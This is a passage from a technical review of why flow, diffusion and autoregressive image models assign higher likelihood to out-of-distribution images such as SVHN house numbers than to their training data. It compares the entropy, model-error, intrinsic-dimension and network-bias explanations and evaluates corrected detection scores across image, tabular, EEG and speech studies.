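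The choice of brightness scale also affects the density of real photographs. Digital images usually store brightness on a curved scale, where a value v between 0 and 1 represents an amount of light of roughly v^2.2. Converting stored values to amounts of light would raise the log-density by 2.8 bits at a dark value of 0.1 and lower it by 1.0 bit at a bright value of 0.9. This difference of 3.8 bits per pixel value is more than three times SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 under Glow. The conversion need not reverse the order of the two datasets, because their average brightness is similar, but it would change how dark and bright images rank within each one.

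The argument shows that a density ranking is meaningful only relative to a choice of coordinates, but it is less useful for explaining the reversal. All the experiments use the same coordinates, and in those coordinates house numbers consistently get higher density than photographs, so a change of coordinates can't explain the pattern. PixelCNNs are a further difficulty because they assign a probability to each whole-number pixel value, and relabelling the values doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their method does not carry over directly to discrete data, but reply that the choice of which inputs to count as distinct is also arbitrary.

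Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection. If the CIFAR-10 source could never produce an image of a house number, its true density at such images is zero. An invertible change of coordinates only divides that density by a stretching factor, so it stays zero and cannot exceed the density at photographs. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the sources of photographs and house numbers are completely separate, because any Gaussian noise in either, however slight, would make its density positive everywhere.

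However, a positive density can still be negligible. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 grey level, and the nearest image that the CIFAR-10 source could produce differs from a given house number by 20 levels per pixel value. The noise would then give the house number a log-density nearly 900,000 bits lower than at that nearest image. By comparison, Glow's log-likelihood is only 3,300 bits higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. Under a perfect model, this kind of overlap would not help house numbers outrank photographs.

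### Model error in a small region

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error lies in the model. They assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, though they acknowledge that nobody can test this. Under that assumption, a model of CIFAR-10 photographs is wrong if it gives SVHN house numbers any density, and badly wrong in that region if it gives them higher density than the photographs.

A model can make this mistake and still generate good images. Their example has a million equally probable in-distribution images and a smaller number of OOD images with a true probability of zero. The model wrongly moves some of the probability to the OOD images, which makes each one slightly more probable than any in-distribution image.

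| Number of OOD images | Share of probability moved | Average negative log-likelihood of in-distribution images (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect model) | 0 | 13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 13.8156 |

In the last row, only one generated image in 10,000 would be OOD, and a test on held-out images could hardly detect the error. The error affects this test less when the model generates fewer OOD images.

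The example applies to real datasets only if simple images are much rarer than complex ones, which Zhang and colleagues consider plausible. Far more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one. In the extreme case, only about 17 million of the roughly 10^7,398 possible images of 32 by 32 pixels are a single colour, one for each possible colour.

They see maximum likelihood as part of the problem. Its penalty grows without limit as the density a model gives a real image approaches zero, but density in the wrong place is penalised only through the small amount of probability it uses up. It therefore favours models that spread density too widely. They trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the density of OOD images as well, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with flows, and the in-distribution likelihood did not suffer.

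They also argue that if the datasets did overlap, a wrong model could be a better detector than a perfect one. To show this, they treated a trained Glow as the true distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse (3.67 BPD against 3.45) but detected CelebA faces slightly better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). They count this odd consequence as a reason to doubt that real datasets overlap.

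In practice, a poorer fit often comes with better detection. In 2025, Montazeran and Köthe reported that partly trained flows mostly matched or beat fully trained ones, especially when the OOD images differed from the training images in content. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a similar result for a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features that a classification network extracts from ImageNet. Detection steadily improved as the researchers gradually replaced the fitted covariances with a spherical one. These results do not refute Zhang and colleagues, since none of the models is close to perfect. But they show that reducing the overall error is not enough. The error has to shrink in the regions where OOD images lie, and held-out likelihood measures almost none of that error.

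### Flattened directions

Kamkari and colleagues agree that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs probably do not overlap. In 2024 they proposed that the regions of misplaced density have so little volume because these regions have fewer dimensions.

The explanation based on dimension starts from the common assumption that natural images lie near surfaces of much lower dimension than the space of all pixel values. For example, a sheet of paper has two dimensions, but a point on a circle drawn on it can move only forwards or backwards along the circle, so the local intrinsic dimension (LID) there is 1. A dataset can consist of several such surfaces with different dimensions, so the LID can vary from image to image. A flow or diffusion model defines a density over the full space, so it can't put all its probability on a surface of zero thickness and instead approximates the surface with a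 very thin layer of high density.

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a mixture of two Gaussians placed far apart in three dimensions. One represents the training data and is wide in two directions, while the other represents the OOD data and is wide in only one. Let the standard deviation be 1 in the wide directions and one ten-millionth in the narrow ones, and let the OOD component have a weight of one millionth. The peak density of each component is about 0.063 times its weight, divided by the product of its three standard deviations.

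| Component | Weight | Widths | LID | Peak density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | nearly 1 | 1, 1, 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 6.3 × 10⁵ |
| OOD data | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷, 1, 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 6.3 × 10⁶ |

The OOD component has ten times the peak density, yet only one sample in a million comes from it. Its small weight divides the density by a million, while squeezing it to a ten-millionth of the width in one further direction multiplies the density by ten million. In general, if the OOD component has weight δ and k more flattened directions than the training component, the ratio of the peaks is about:

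δ · (long width / flattened width)^k

The exponent matters most, so the next table increases the number of flattened directions while keeping the weight at one in a million. The last column gives the flattened width at which the two peaks would be equal.

| Extra flattened directions | OOD peak relative to training peak, at width 10⁻⁷ | Width that makes the peaks equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.000001 |
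| 2 | 10⁸ | 0.001 |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10^694 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 10^6,994 | 0.986 |

The component has to be extraordinarily thin if there is only one extra direction, but with a thousand, being 1.4% narrower in each is enough to cancel a weight of one in a million. Images have thousands of directions, so modest differences in width can produce enormous density ratios. Suppose house numbers were narrower than photographs by a factor of 8 in 1,200 directions, as smooth sky was narrower than fur in the earlier example. This would add 3,600 bits to their log-density. The model could give house numbers a total weight of 2^−300, or about one in 10^90, so small that nobody would ever see it generate one, and they would still have the 3,300-bit advantage that Glow gave to SVHN.

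The last rows of the table also show that dimension is a simplification. The product of all the widths sets the density, so a component that is slightly narrower in a thousand directions can have a higher density without having lost a dimension in any ordinary sense. The logarithm of that product is, up to a constant, the entropy of the Gaussian. Kamkari and colleagues note that their account partly agrees with the entropy account, with dimension as the measure of complexity. The main difference is that they measure the complexity of the model's density around each image rather than that of a dataset's true distribution, which lets them drop the assumption that the datasets overlap.

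### Estimating the dimension inside a trained model

Most methods for measuring LID count the data points near a given point. That won't work here, because the model generates no samples near OOD images. Kamkari and colleagues therefore derive LID from the model itself.

For a flow, the local intrinsic dimension (LID) estimate comes from the map from latents to images. This map turns a small sphere around a latent vector into an ellipsoid around the image. The lengths of the ellipsoid's axes relative to the sphere's radius are the singular values of the map's derivative matrix. Long axes are directions in which the image can vary, while very short axes are directions that the map almost flattens. The LID estimate is the number of singular values above a threshold τ. If the singular values were 1, 0.5 and 0.0000001 and τ were 0.001, the estimate would be 2. Because the flow is invertible,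 none of its singular values is exactly zero, so the estimate always depends on τ.

In a flow, the LID estimate is related to the likelihood because both depend on the same singular values. The volume term is minus the sum of their logarithms, so flattened directions raise the volume term and lower the LID estimate. SVHN's advantage under Glow came from the volume term, so a low LID estimate for SVHN partly reflects the same flattening. The two measures can still differ, because the LID estimate depends on a count of short axes and the volume term on a sum of logarithms.

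For diffusion models, they adapt a method that Stanczuk and colleagues proposed in 2022. It uses the score, the direction in which a slightly noisy image becomes more probable:

1. Add a small amount of noise to the image many times, to make more noisy copies than the image has pixel values.
2. Compute the score at each copy. If the density lies in a thin layer, the score points straight back towards the layer, at right angles to it.
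3. Count the independent directions among these scores, ignoring those with singular values below τ.
4. Subtract the count from the number of pixel values.

For example, the scores around a flat sheet in three-dimensional space are all perpendicular to the sheet. They span one independent direction, so the estimated dimension is 3 − 1 = 2. The noising process used here also shrinks the image, so the researchers add half of each noisy image to its score. They call this an ad hoc correction and report that it makes little difference.

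No single value of τ worked well for all datasets, so Kamkari and colleagues tuned it using 80 training images. They estimated the dimension of these images from their nearest neighbours in the training set, then adjusted τ until the model's average estimate matched. This requires no OOD images.

They checked the method on artificial data whose dimension they knew. One dataset was a lollipop shape made up of a disc (LID 2), a stick (LID 1) and a separate point (LID 0), and both kinds of model gave accurate estimates except near the edges. The other datasets had 800 variables, of which only 50 to 200 were independent, and the estimates settled at the correct number over a range of thresholds. Estimates for real images are harder to judge. The diffusion estimates differ greatly from those of established methods, and the researchers suggest that detection still works because it depends only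 on how the images rank by LID.

They also connect LID to probability mass. Near a line, doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the probability inside it. Near a surface, it multiplies the probability by four, and in general by 2^LID. If two images have the same density but different LIDs, the probability around the image with the lower LID grows more slowly as the ball expands. High density with low LID is therefore a sign that little probability lies nearby.

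### Why only simpler images, and why these ones

The dimension account predicts that the reversal is one-way. Suppose a model trained on house numbers gave photographs a higher density than house numbers. Photographs vary in more directions, so this density would extend over a large volume and add up to a large probability. The model would then generate photographs, and it never does. A model trained on photographs can give house numbers a higher density without generating them, because they occupy a much smaller volume. In the trained flows and diffusion models, LID estimates were lower for house numbers than for photographs, and lower for digits than for clothing.

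Digits generated by the MNIST flow nearly always get lower likelihoods than images of clothing, even though the clothing images are more complex. This seems to contradict the account, but the LID estimates suggest an explanation. Real digits have lower estimates than clothing, but generated digits evidently have higher ones, since combining likelihood with LID separates them from clothing almost perfectly when likelihood alone ranks them the wrong way round. The flow's own samples appear to vary in many directions in which real digits do not. The relevant quantity is therefore the shape of the model's density around an image, which can't be inferred from how simple the image looks.

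Kamkari et al. and Zhang et al. disagree less about model error than they suggest. Kamkari et al. reject poor fit as the cause because generated images score low, but this rules out only an error in the overall fit. Both papers describe a model that generates well but misplaces density in a region of negligible probability, and whether to call this an error is mostly a question of terminology.

Neither explanation implies that out-of-distribution images must receive a higher likelihood than in-distribution ones. Low dimension lets a model assign high density while using little probability, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Omniglot's characters are simple, yet the diffusion model trained on FashionMNIST usually gave them a lower likelihood than clothing. Similarly, a single fixed image of noise is one point, with dimension zero, so a model could place a very tall spike of density on it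 using almost no probability. There are vastly more noise images than images of house numbers, but trained models give noise a very low likelihood.

Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that without a further reason it would look like an "unbelievable coincidence" that the misplaced density falls on the very datasets researchers happened to test. They take that reason from the work of Kirichenko and colleagues and of Schirrmeister and colleagues on high-frequency features, which house numbers share with photographs but random noise does not. The high-frequency bias therefore explains which images receive the extra density, and the dimension account explains why the model still doesn't generate them.

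The two explanations may also describe the same directions in image space. A network that predicts near-zero differences between neighbouring pixels in a smooth area gives those differences narrow distributions, and each narrow distribution is a flattened direction. An image of a house number with large smooth areas would then have a low LID because its fine detail is predictable. Researchers could test this using the singular values of a trained flow, because each has a corresponding direction, which is a pattern of pixel changes. Kamkari and colleagues count the small singular values but do not report whether the corresponding patterns are mostly fine detail.

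## First dispute: is the cause in the network or in the data?

The local-detail and multi-scale accounts attribute much of the reversal to the network, while the simplicity account attributes it to the images. They predict different results when researchers change the network but keep the images, or change the images but keep the network.

If coupling layers or convolutions cause the reversal, a network without them trained on the same images should rank the OOD images correctly, even if it fits the training images equally well. If the images are the cause, all networks that fit them well should produce much the same ranking.

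Suppose we train the same type of network on data in which neighbouring values have no special relation. The reversal should weaken if its cause is a bias towards predicting values from their neighbours. If the cause is low entropy, the reversal should occur in any kind of data, provided the OOD data are simple enough compared with the training data.

Neither the network nor the data alone can fully explain why out-of-distribution images get higher likelihood. PixelCNNs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models all assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to in-distribution images, so coupling layers are not necessary for the effect. But changing a flow's masks weakened the effect, and flows and diffusion models gave different results on Omniglot.

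### Changing the network

Weak-lensing maps show how matter is spread across the sky, based on how it distorts the light of distant galaxies. Diao, Dai and Seljak (2025), in *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps*, compared Glow with a flow-matching model on simulated maps. They scored 304 ordinary maps of 128×128 pixels and three altered versions of such maps:

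- Smoothed: a Gaussian blur with a width of 1.5 pixels.
- Scaled: every value halved.
- Masked: half of the map hidden in a chessboard pattern of 4×4-pixel squares.

Diao and colleagues report that Glow misjudged the altered maps, while the flow-matching model identified them all. They conclude that continuous flows have less inductive bias from their architecture. They show the result in histograms of log-density and give no AUROC for Glow.

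This is weaker evidence against Glow than it seems, because the correct density of an altered map may well be higher. If the maps were Gaussian random fields with mean zero, halving every value would raise the log-density by 0.54 bits per pixel on average, as in the earlier example of a Gaussian with half the spread. Similarly, the blur would raise it by about 0.7 bits. Lensing maps are not Gaussian, but those in the study include independent Gaussian noise in every pixel, so the calculation should roughly apply. A network that gave the halved or smoothed maps a higher density could therefore be right. The detection method of Diao and colleagues can flag densities that are too high as well as too low, so it does not need the network to give an altered map a low density.

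The two networks may also differ in how well they fit ordinary maps, and the comparison does not control for this. Flow matching does not always avoid the reversal, since the flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

In a subtler test, the OOD maps included the effects of gas and stars, which the training simulations left out. The two continuous models, flow matching and diffusion, detected this difference with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85, better than an earlier multi-scale flow at roughly 0.65 or more. None of the three showed a reversal, so the test can't show whether changing the network would remove one.

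TarFlow would be a better test because it has neither coupling layers nor a multi-scale architecture. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an OOD test of TarFlow or of STARFlow, which applies a similar design to compressed images. The PixelCNN results suggest that TarFlow would also assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to in-distribution images, because both models predict each part of an image from earlier parts. However, TarFlow's transformers can use all the preceding patches, which might make it more sensitive to unfamiliar content.

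In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow without convolutions. They first used independent component analysis (ICA) to describe each image as a sum of fixed patterns whose strengths are approximately independent. This reduced the image to a shorter list of numbers, the strengths of its patterns. They then trained a Real NVP with fully connected networks on these strengths. The table gives its likelihood AUROCs.

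| Trained on | OOD images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

The reversal on SVHN therefore doesn't require convolutions, or even an input that keeps neighbouring pixels together. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it also remains clear with only 30 ICA components. ICA usually keeps the patterns that account for the most variance, which in photographs are broad and smooth, so these components probably contain little fine detail. If so, fine detail can be only part of the cause.

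Image resolution seems to be a large part of the cause. When Kim and colleagues shrank the images from 32×32 to 16×16 pixels and trained Glow on them, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.072 to 0.359. Shrinking removes the finest detail, but it also leaves only a quarter as many pixel values.

### Tabular data

In tabular data, each row lists separate measurements, such as a patient's age and test results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on two tabular datasets in 2020. Anomalous rows had lower likelihoods on average than normal rows, but the two groups overlapped considerably. Kim and colleagues tested 47 datasets, training a constant-volume coupling flow called NICE on half of the normal rows in each.

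The flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 detectors compared. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast (0.465). Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the dataset may be hard.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the reversal is rare in tabular data. One is that most of the datasets have fewer than 100 variables, far fewer than an image has. If each independent variable adds the same amount to the average gap in log-likelihood, the gap grows in proportion to the number of variables, but its random spread grows only with the square root of that number. More variables therefore make a reversal more consistent, but they do the same for a correct ranking, as the last row of the table shows. In the lensing study, too, the flow-matching model detected the gas and stars perfectly once the maps covered a larger area of sky.

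But a reversal can occur even with few variables. If the training data again follow a standard Gaussian and the OOD data follow a Gaussian with half the spread, a perfect model's AUROC is 0.30 with one variable, 0.20 with two, and 0.02 with ten. If anomalies in tabular datasets were often this tightly clustered relative to the normal rows, reversals would be common. Anomalies such as faults and fraud may more often be scattered, in which case the entropy account would also predict a correct ranking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the entropies of the real datasets are unknown.

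Their other reason is that tabular variables are less strongly related than pixels. As a rough measure of this, they divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of variables, which gave 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tabular datasets. This fits the local-detail account. But the tabular flow also used fully connected networks, so both the data and the network differ from those in most image experiments.

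### Features from pre-trained networks

Another way to change the data is to replace each image with features from a network already trained on images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this weakened the reversal in flows, and Ding and colleagues found the same with diffusion models. Their model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, while one trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classification network assigned higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

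Replacing pixels with features changes several things at once. The features have fewer dimensions than the pixels, their values need not vary smoothly from one position to the next, and a classification network tends to discard detail that is irrelevant to classification. The diffusion network also changes, because a list of features has no image grid for convolutions to use.

In their ImageNet experiments, Ding and colleagues removed some of these confounds by training the same kind of diffusion network, with the same settings, on 768 features per image from different encoders. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. DINO learns to give similar features to different crops of the same image, and DINOv2 is its successor. The ViT encoder learns from class labels. The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset. The nearest-neighbour detector has no density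 model and measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

| Encoder | Likelihood, average of four OOD datasets | Likelihood, iNaturalist | Nearest neighbours, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.414 | 0.480 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| ViT with labels | 0.952 | 0.991 | 0.947 |

MAE and DINO are the cleanest comparison because the two encoders have the same architecture and were trained on the same images. Only their training tasks differ, yet the average AUROC is 0.638 with MAE and 0.872 with DINO. The number of dimensions and the design of the diffusion network cannot explain this difference, so it must come from what the features represent.

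With MAE features, the likelihood is even mildly reversed on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. The nearest-neighbour detector also does slightly worse than guessing, so the fault probably lies in the features, which fail to separate the two datasets, rather than in the diffusion model.

The density model can also fail when the features are good. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained diffusion models on features from ResNet-18 classifiers. The likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933. For a 200-class version of ImageNet, its average AUROC was only 0.522 against similar datasets and 0.638 against less similar ones. Nearest neighbours reached 0.816 and 0.932 with the same features, so the features contained the necessary information. Even a single Gaussian fitted to them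 did better than the diffusion model, at 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect their diffusion network was too small for 200 classes.

Comparisons between networks have to control for fit, because a difference in fit can make either network look better at detection, depending on the data. In pixel space, detection often worsened as models improved. But when Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion network on DINOv2 features, detection improved as fit improved.

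### Brain recordings and speech

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching UNet on two-second segments from 19 electrodes. Each electrode recorded 100 measurements per second, so a segment contains 3,800 numbers, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image. They then compared the likelihoods of altered test segments with those of the originals.

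Flat segments had the highest likelihoods, much like the constant images in the Glow experiments, and segments with violent disturbances had the lowest. Filtering out part of the signal also raised the likelihood. The original recordings covered frequencies from 1 to 50 Hz (cycles per second). The next table shows the approximate share of this range that each filter removes and the resulting AUROCs for models trained on two hospital datasets, TUAB and CAUEEG. The shares were calculated for this report from the filter cutoffs.

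| Frequencies removed | Share of the range | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 Hz | 2% | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| Below 4 Hz | 6% | 0.445 | 0.408 |
| Above 45 Hz | 10% | 0.461 | 0.446 |
| Below 8 Hz | 14% | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Above 30 Hz | 41% | 0.246 | 0.186 |
| Above 15 Hz | 71% | 0.016 | 0.007 |

Removing low frequencies also raises the likelihood, so the effect is not specific to fine detail. With one small exception, the AUROC falls as the filter removes more of the frequency range. A Gaussian model of the signal would behave similarly. Setting any frequency component to zero raises its log-likelihood by half a nat on average, as with a flow's latents, so the total gain depends on how many components the filter removes. High frequencies contribute most to this gain because there are more of them, and the explanation does not require the network to treat them differently.

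Bomatter and Gouk also shuffled the electrodes, which can make a signal from the front of the head appear at the back. Shuffling cannot lower the entropy of the dataset, so the entropy formula predicts a lower average likelihood under a perfect model. The shuffled segments did usually score lower, with AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.879 when all the electrodes were shuffled. The filters and the shuffle changed the likelihood in opposite directions, and both results support the entropy account.

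Poor fit is unlikely to explain the reversal in this case. When Bomatter and Gouk changed the sampling rate to make segments look smoother, likelihood became worse at detecting those segments as the training set grew.

The evidence from speech is much thinner. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a flow-matching transformer trained on about 100,000 hours of speech to detect mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. Their example of the likelihood paradox is one mispronounced vowel in "cat" that scored higher than a correct pronunciation. Across the dataset, however, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.641, so mispronounced sounds usually scored lower than correct ones. A mispronounced vowel is not obviously simpler than a correct one, so the entropy account does not predict a reversal here.

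### Tests with a known density

For SVHN, the evidence suggests that the cause is more likely to be in the data than in any particular network design. The reversal persisted after the removal of coupling layers, convolutions and multi-scale levels, but disappeared when models of the same general type were trained on suitable features. The EEG results extend the pattern beyond images. Network design could still determine the outcome in less extreme cases, and none of these experiments compares a model's density on OOD data with the correct density, which requires artificial data.

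Diao and colleagues checked their flow-matching model on Gaussian random fields, for which a formula gives the exact density. They trained it on 120,000 fields of 64×64 pixels and tested it on 1,024 new ones. The estimated log-densities scattered around the correct values by about 6, presumably in nats, which is small compared with the standard deviation of the true log-density across such fields, about 45 nats. But the test fields came from the same distribution as the training fields, so the check doesn't show how the model behaves on OOD data, and it didn't include Glow.

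Kim and colleagues tested OOD data with a known density. They trained NICE and Real NVP flows on 10,000 points from one Gaussian and used another Gaussian, with the same entropy but a different mean, as the OOD data. A perfect model would give the training Gaussian the higher average likelihood. In most settings, however, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of variables grew into the thousands. When they swapped the two Gaussians, the AUROC was usually 1.

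The failure disappeared when Kim and colleagues replaced the activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to its internal values, with a hyperbolic tangent. Because the data were unchanged, this is direct evidence that a detail of the network can determine whether detection works. It is not evidence about the reversal itself, because the AUROC approached chance without falling clearly below it. The new activation function may also have changed how well the flows fitted the training data, and Kim and colleagues do not rule out a problem with optimisation.

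An experiment that separated the causes would combine these designs:

1. Generate training images from a known density with a realistic mix of coarse and fine detail. A trained generative model could serve as the true distribution, as Glow did for Zhang and colleagues.
2. Train a convolutional Glow, a fully connected flow, TarFlow and a diffusion model on these images, and stop each one at the same held-out likelihood.
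3. Score OOD images of lower, equal and higher entropy, and compare each network's log-densities with the true ones.
4. Repeat the experiment after rearranging the pixels of every image in the same random order.

The rearrangement leaves the true likelihoods, the entropies and the number of dimensions unchanged, but neighbouring pixels are no longer related. If the data alone determine the ranking, all the networks should reproduce the true order before and after the rearrangement. If equally well-fitted networks disagree, or if their rankings change after the rearrangement, inductive bias must be the cause.

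Some of the OOD images should have a true density of practically zero, as house numbers may have under the real distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. A high likelihood for those images would be an error, and the experiment would show whether different networks make the same error.

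## Second dispute: does a successful correction confirm its explanation?

Several explanations have led to corrected scores for detecting OOD images. The score based on the simplicity account subtracts an image's compressed size from its BPD, the one based on the multi-scale account uses only a flow's last level, and the one based on the dimension account combines likelihood with LID. When such a score works, its designers tend to treat this as evidence for their explanation. Kamkari and colleagues, for example, call their detection results "strong evidence" for the link between the reversal and LID.

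A score's success is strong evidence for an explanation only if the score would probably fail if the explanation were false. Photographs and images of house numbers differ in contrast, smoothness, file size and LID. A score based on any of these properties could therefore separate them, even if a different property raised the likelihood.

### Likelihood ratios and background pixels

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attribute high out-of-distribution likelihoods to the background in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which studies both DNA and images. They trained a network on DNA sequences from known bacteria, but its likelihoods barely distinguished these from sequences of other bacteria (AUROC 0.626). The likelihoods depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters in a sequence that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. The researchers argue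 that the area behind the object plays a similar role in an image.

They assume that every pixel value belongs either to the background, B, or to the meaningful part of the image, S, and that the two parts are independent:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

Nobody knows which pixels belong to which part, so they train a second model, p₀, on damaged copies of the training images. In each copy, they replace a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%, with other values. The damage should destroy the objects but leave the general statistics of the background intact. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

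LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models give the background the same likelihood, the background cancels in the likelihood ratio and only the meaningful part of the image contributes. Serrà and colleagues object that the method depends on both models fitting the background equally well, and on two adjustable settings. Ren and colleagues chose these settings using OOD datasets other than the one being tested. For the test on SVHN, for example, they used grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs.

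Whether the background cancels seems to depend on the type of model. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (Cai and Li, 2022) tested the ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.129 to 0.949 with PixelCNN++, but only from 0.070 to 0.161 with Glow.

The earlier example of sky and fur suggests a reason, although neither paper gives it. Suppose the damage replaces a tenth of the values. In a mid-grey area, a replaced value is off by about 74 levels. If a coupling layer has a single scale per value, that scale must be large enough to cover these outliers, so the expected error grows from 1 grey level to about 23 in the sky and from 8 to about 25 in the fur. The background model then gives both areas nearly the same density, and subtracting its log-likelihood leaves almost all of the sky's 3-bit advantage.

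PixelCNN++ predicts each value with a mixture of several curves, so a narrow curve can describe the intact values and a wide one the replaced values. An intact value then loses only about 0.15 bits in either area, and the sky's advantage cancels out. A real flow has many layers and can partly approximate this mixture, so the difference between the two models should be smaller in practice.

Subtraction can also work with flows, as it did when Schirrmeister and colleagues used a Glow trained on undamaged Tiny Images as the second model. A ratio may therefore fail because its background model is wrong, so its failure is weak evidence about whether shared background statistics caused the reversal.

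### The same models in both directions

Published scores are hard to compare because each paper trains its own models. In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues applied several scores to the same spline flows and diffusion models. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model and score | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN images | CIFAR-10 model, CelebA images | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 images | SVHN model, CelebA images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
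| Flow: likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Flow: complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Flow: steepness of the density | 0.722 | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| Flow: likelihood with LID | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion: likelihood ratio | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.326 | 0.357 |
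| Diffusion: reconstruction | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Diffusion: likelihood with LID | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Steepness is the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixel values. The reconstruction score uses a pre-trained network to help measure how much an image changes after noise is added and the diffusion model removes it. Goodier and Campbell's diffusion version of the likelihood ratio uses the model's losses at several noise levels.

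Several corrections improve detection with the CIFAR-10 model but worsen it with the SVHN model, where plain likelihood already works. The complexity correction lowers the SVHN model's AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771, and the flow's likelihood ratio lowers it to 0.302. Kamkari and colleagues conclude that these methods "overfit" to the reversed pairs. They tried a range of weights for the subtracted term and report the best results, so a poor choice of weight doesn't explain the lower scores.

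The loss contradicts a prediction by Serrà and colleagues. They argue that a general-purpose compressor predicts unfamiliar images, simple or complex, better than the trained model does, so their score should detect both kinds. In their own tests with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the score improved the AUROC from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs and from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA. But both datasets usually compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10, so subtracting the compressed size helps separate them from it. A compressor that uses many more bits than necessary on photographs would make more complex OOD images look familiar.

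The results on faces also depend heavily on the experiment. The complexity correction scored 0.863 on CelebA in the original paper but 0.479 in the later comparison, which used a different flow and a tightly cropped version of the faces. Likelihood with LID also does only moderately well on this pair, scoring about 0.65 with both kinds of model. An autoencoder built specifically for OOD detection scored 0.887.

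### How easily a score can separate house numbers

Likelihood with LID is the only flow score in the table that never does worse than plain likelihood, largely because of how Kamkari and colleagues measured it. Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its LID estimate both exceed a threshold. They tried many pairs of thresholds on the test images and calculated the AUROC from the best trade-offs between correct and false acceptances. If the LID threshold is low enough to reject nothing, the detector uses likelihood alone. The AUROC therefore can't fall below that of plain likelihood, apart from small errors due to trying only a sample of pairs.

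The next table gives the flow's AUROCs for each quantity separately, and for negated likelihood as a comparison.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Negated likelihood | LID alone | Likelihood with LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

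In all four cases, the combined AUROC equals the higher of the two separate AUROCs, and LID alone does about as well as negated likelihood. The diffusion models follow the same pattern, except that LID clearly beats negated likelihood for FashionMNIST against MNIST (0.912 versus 0.760).

The detector could still be useful. Its builder could set each threshold to reject the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images. This would require no OOD images and would wrongly reject at most 10% of familiar images in total. This rule might well detect both house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model and photographs under an SVHN model, but the published AUROCs do not measure this.

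The low LID estimates for house numbers support the dimension account, since estimates higher than those for photographs would have counted against it. However, a low LID could accompany a high likelihood without causing it, because smoothness could produce both.

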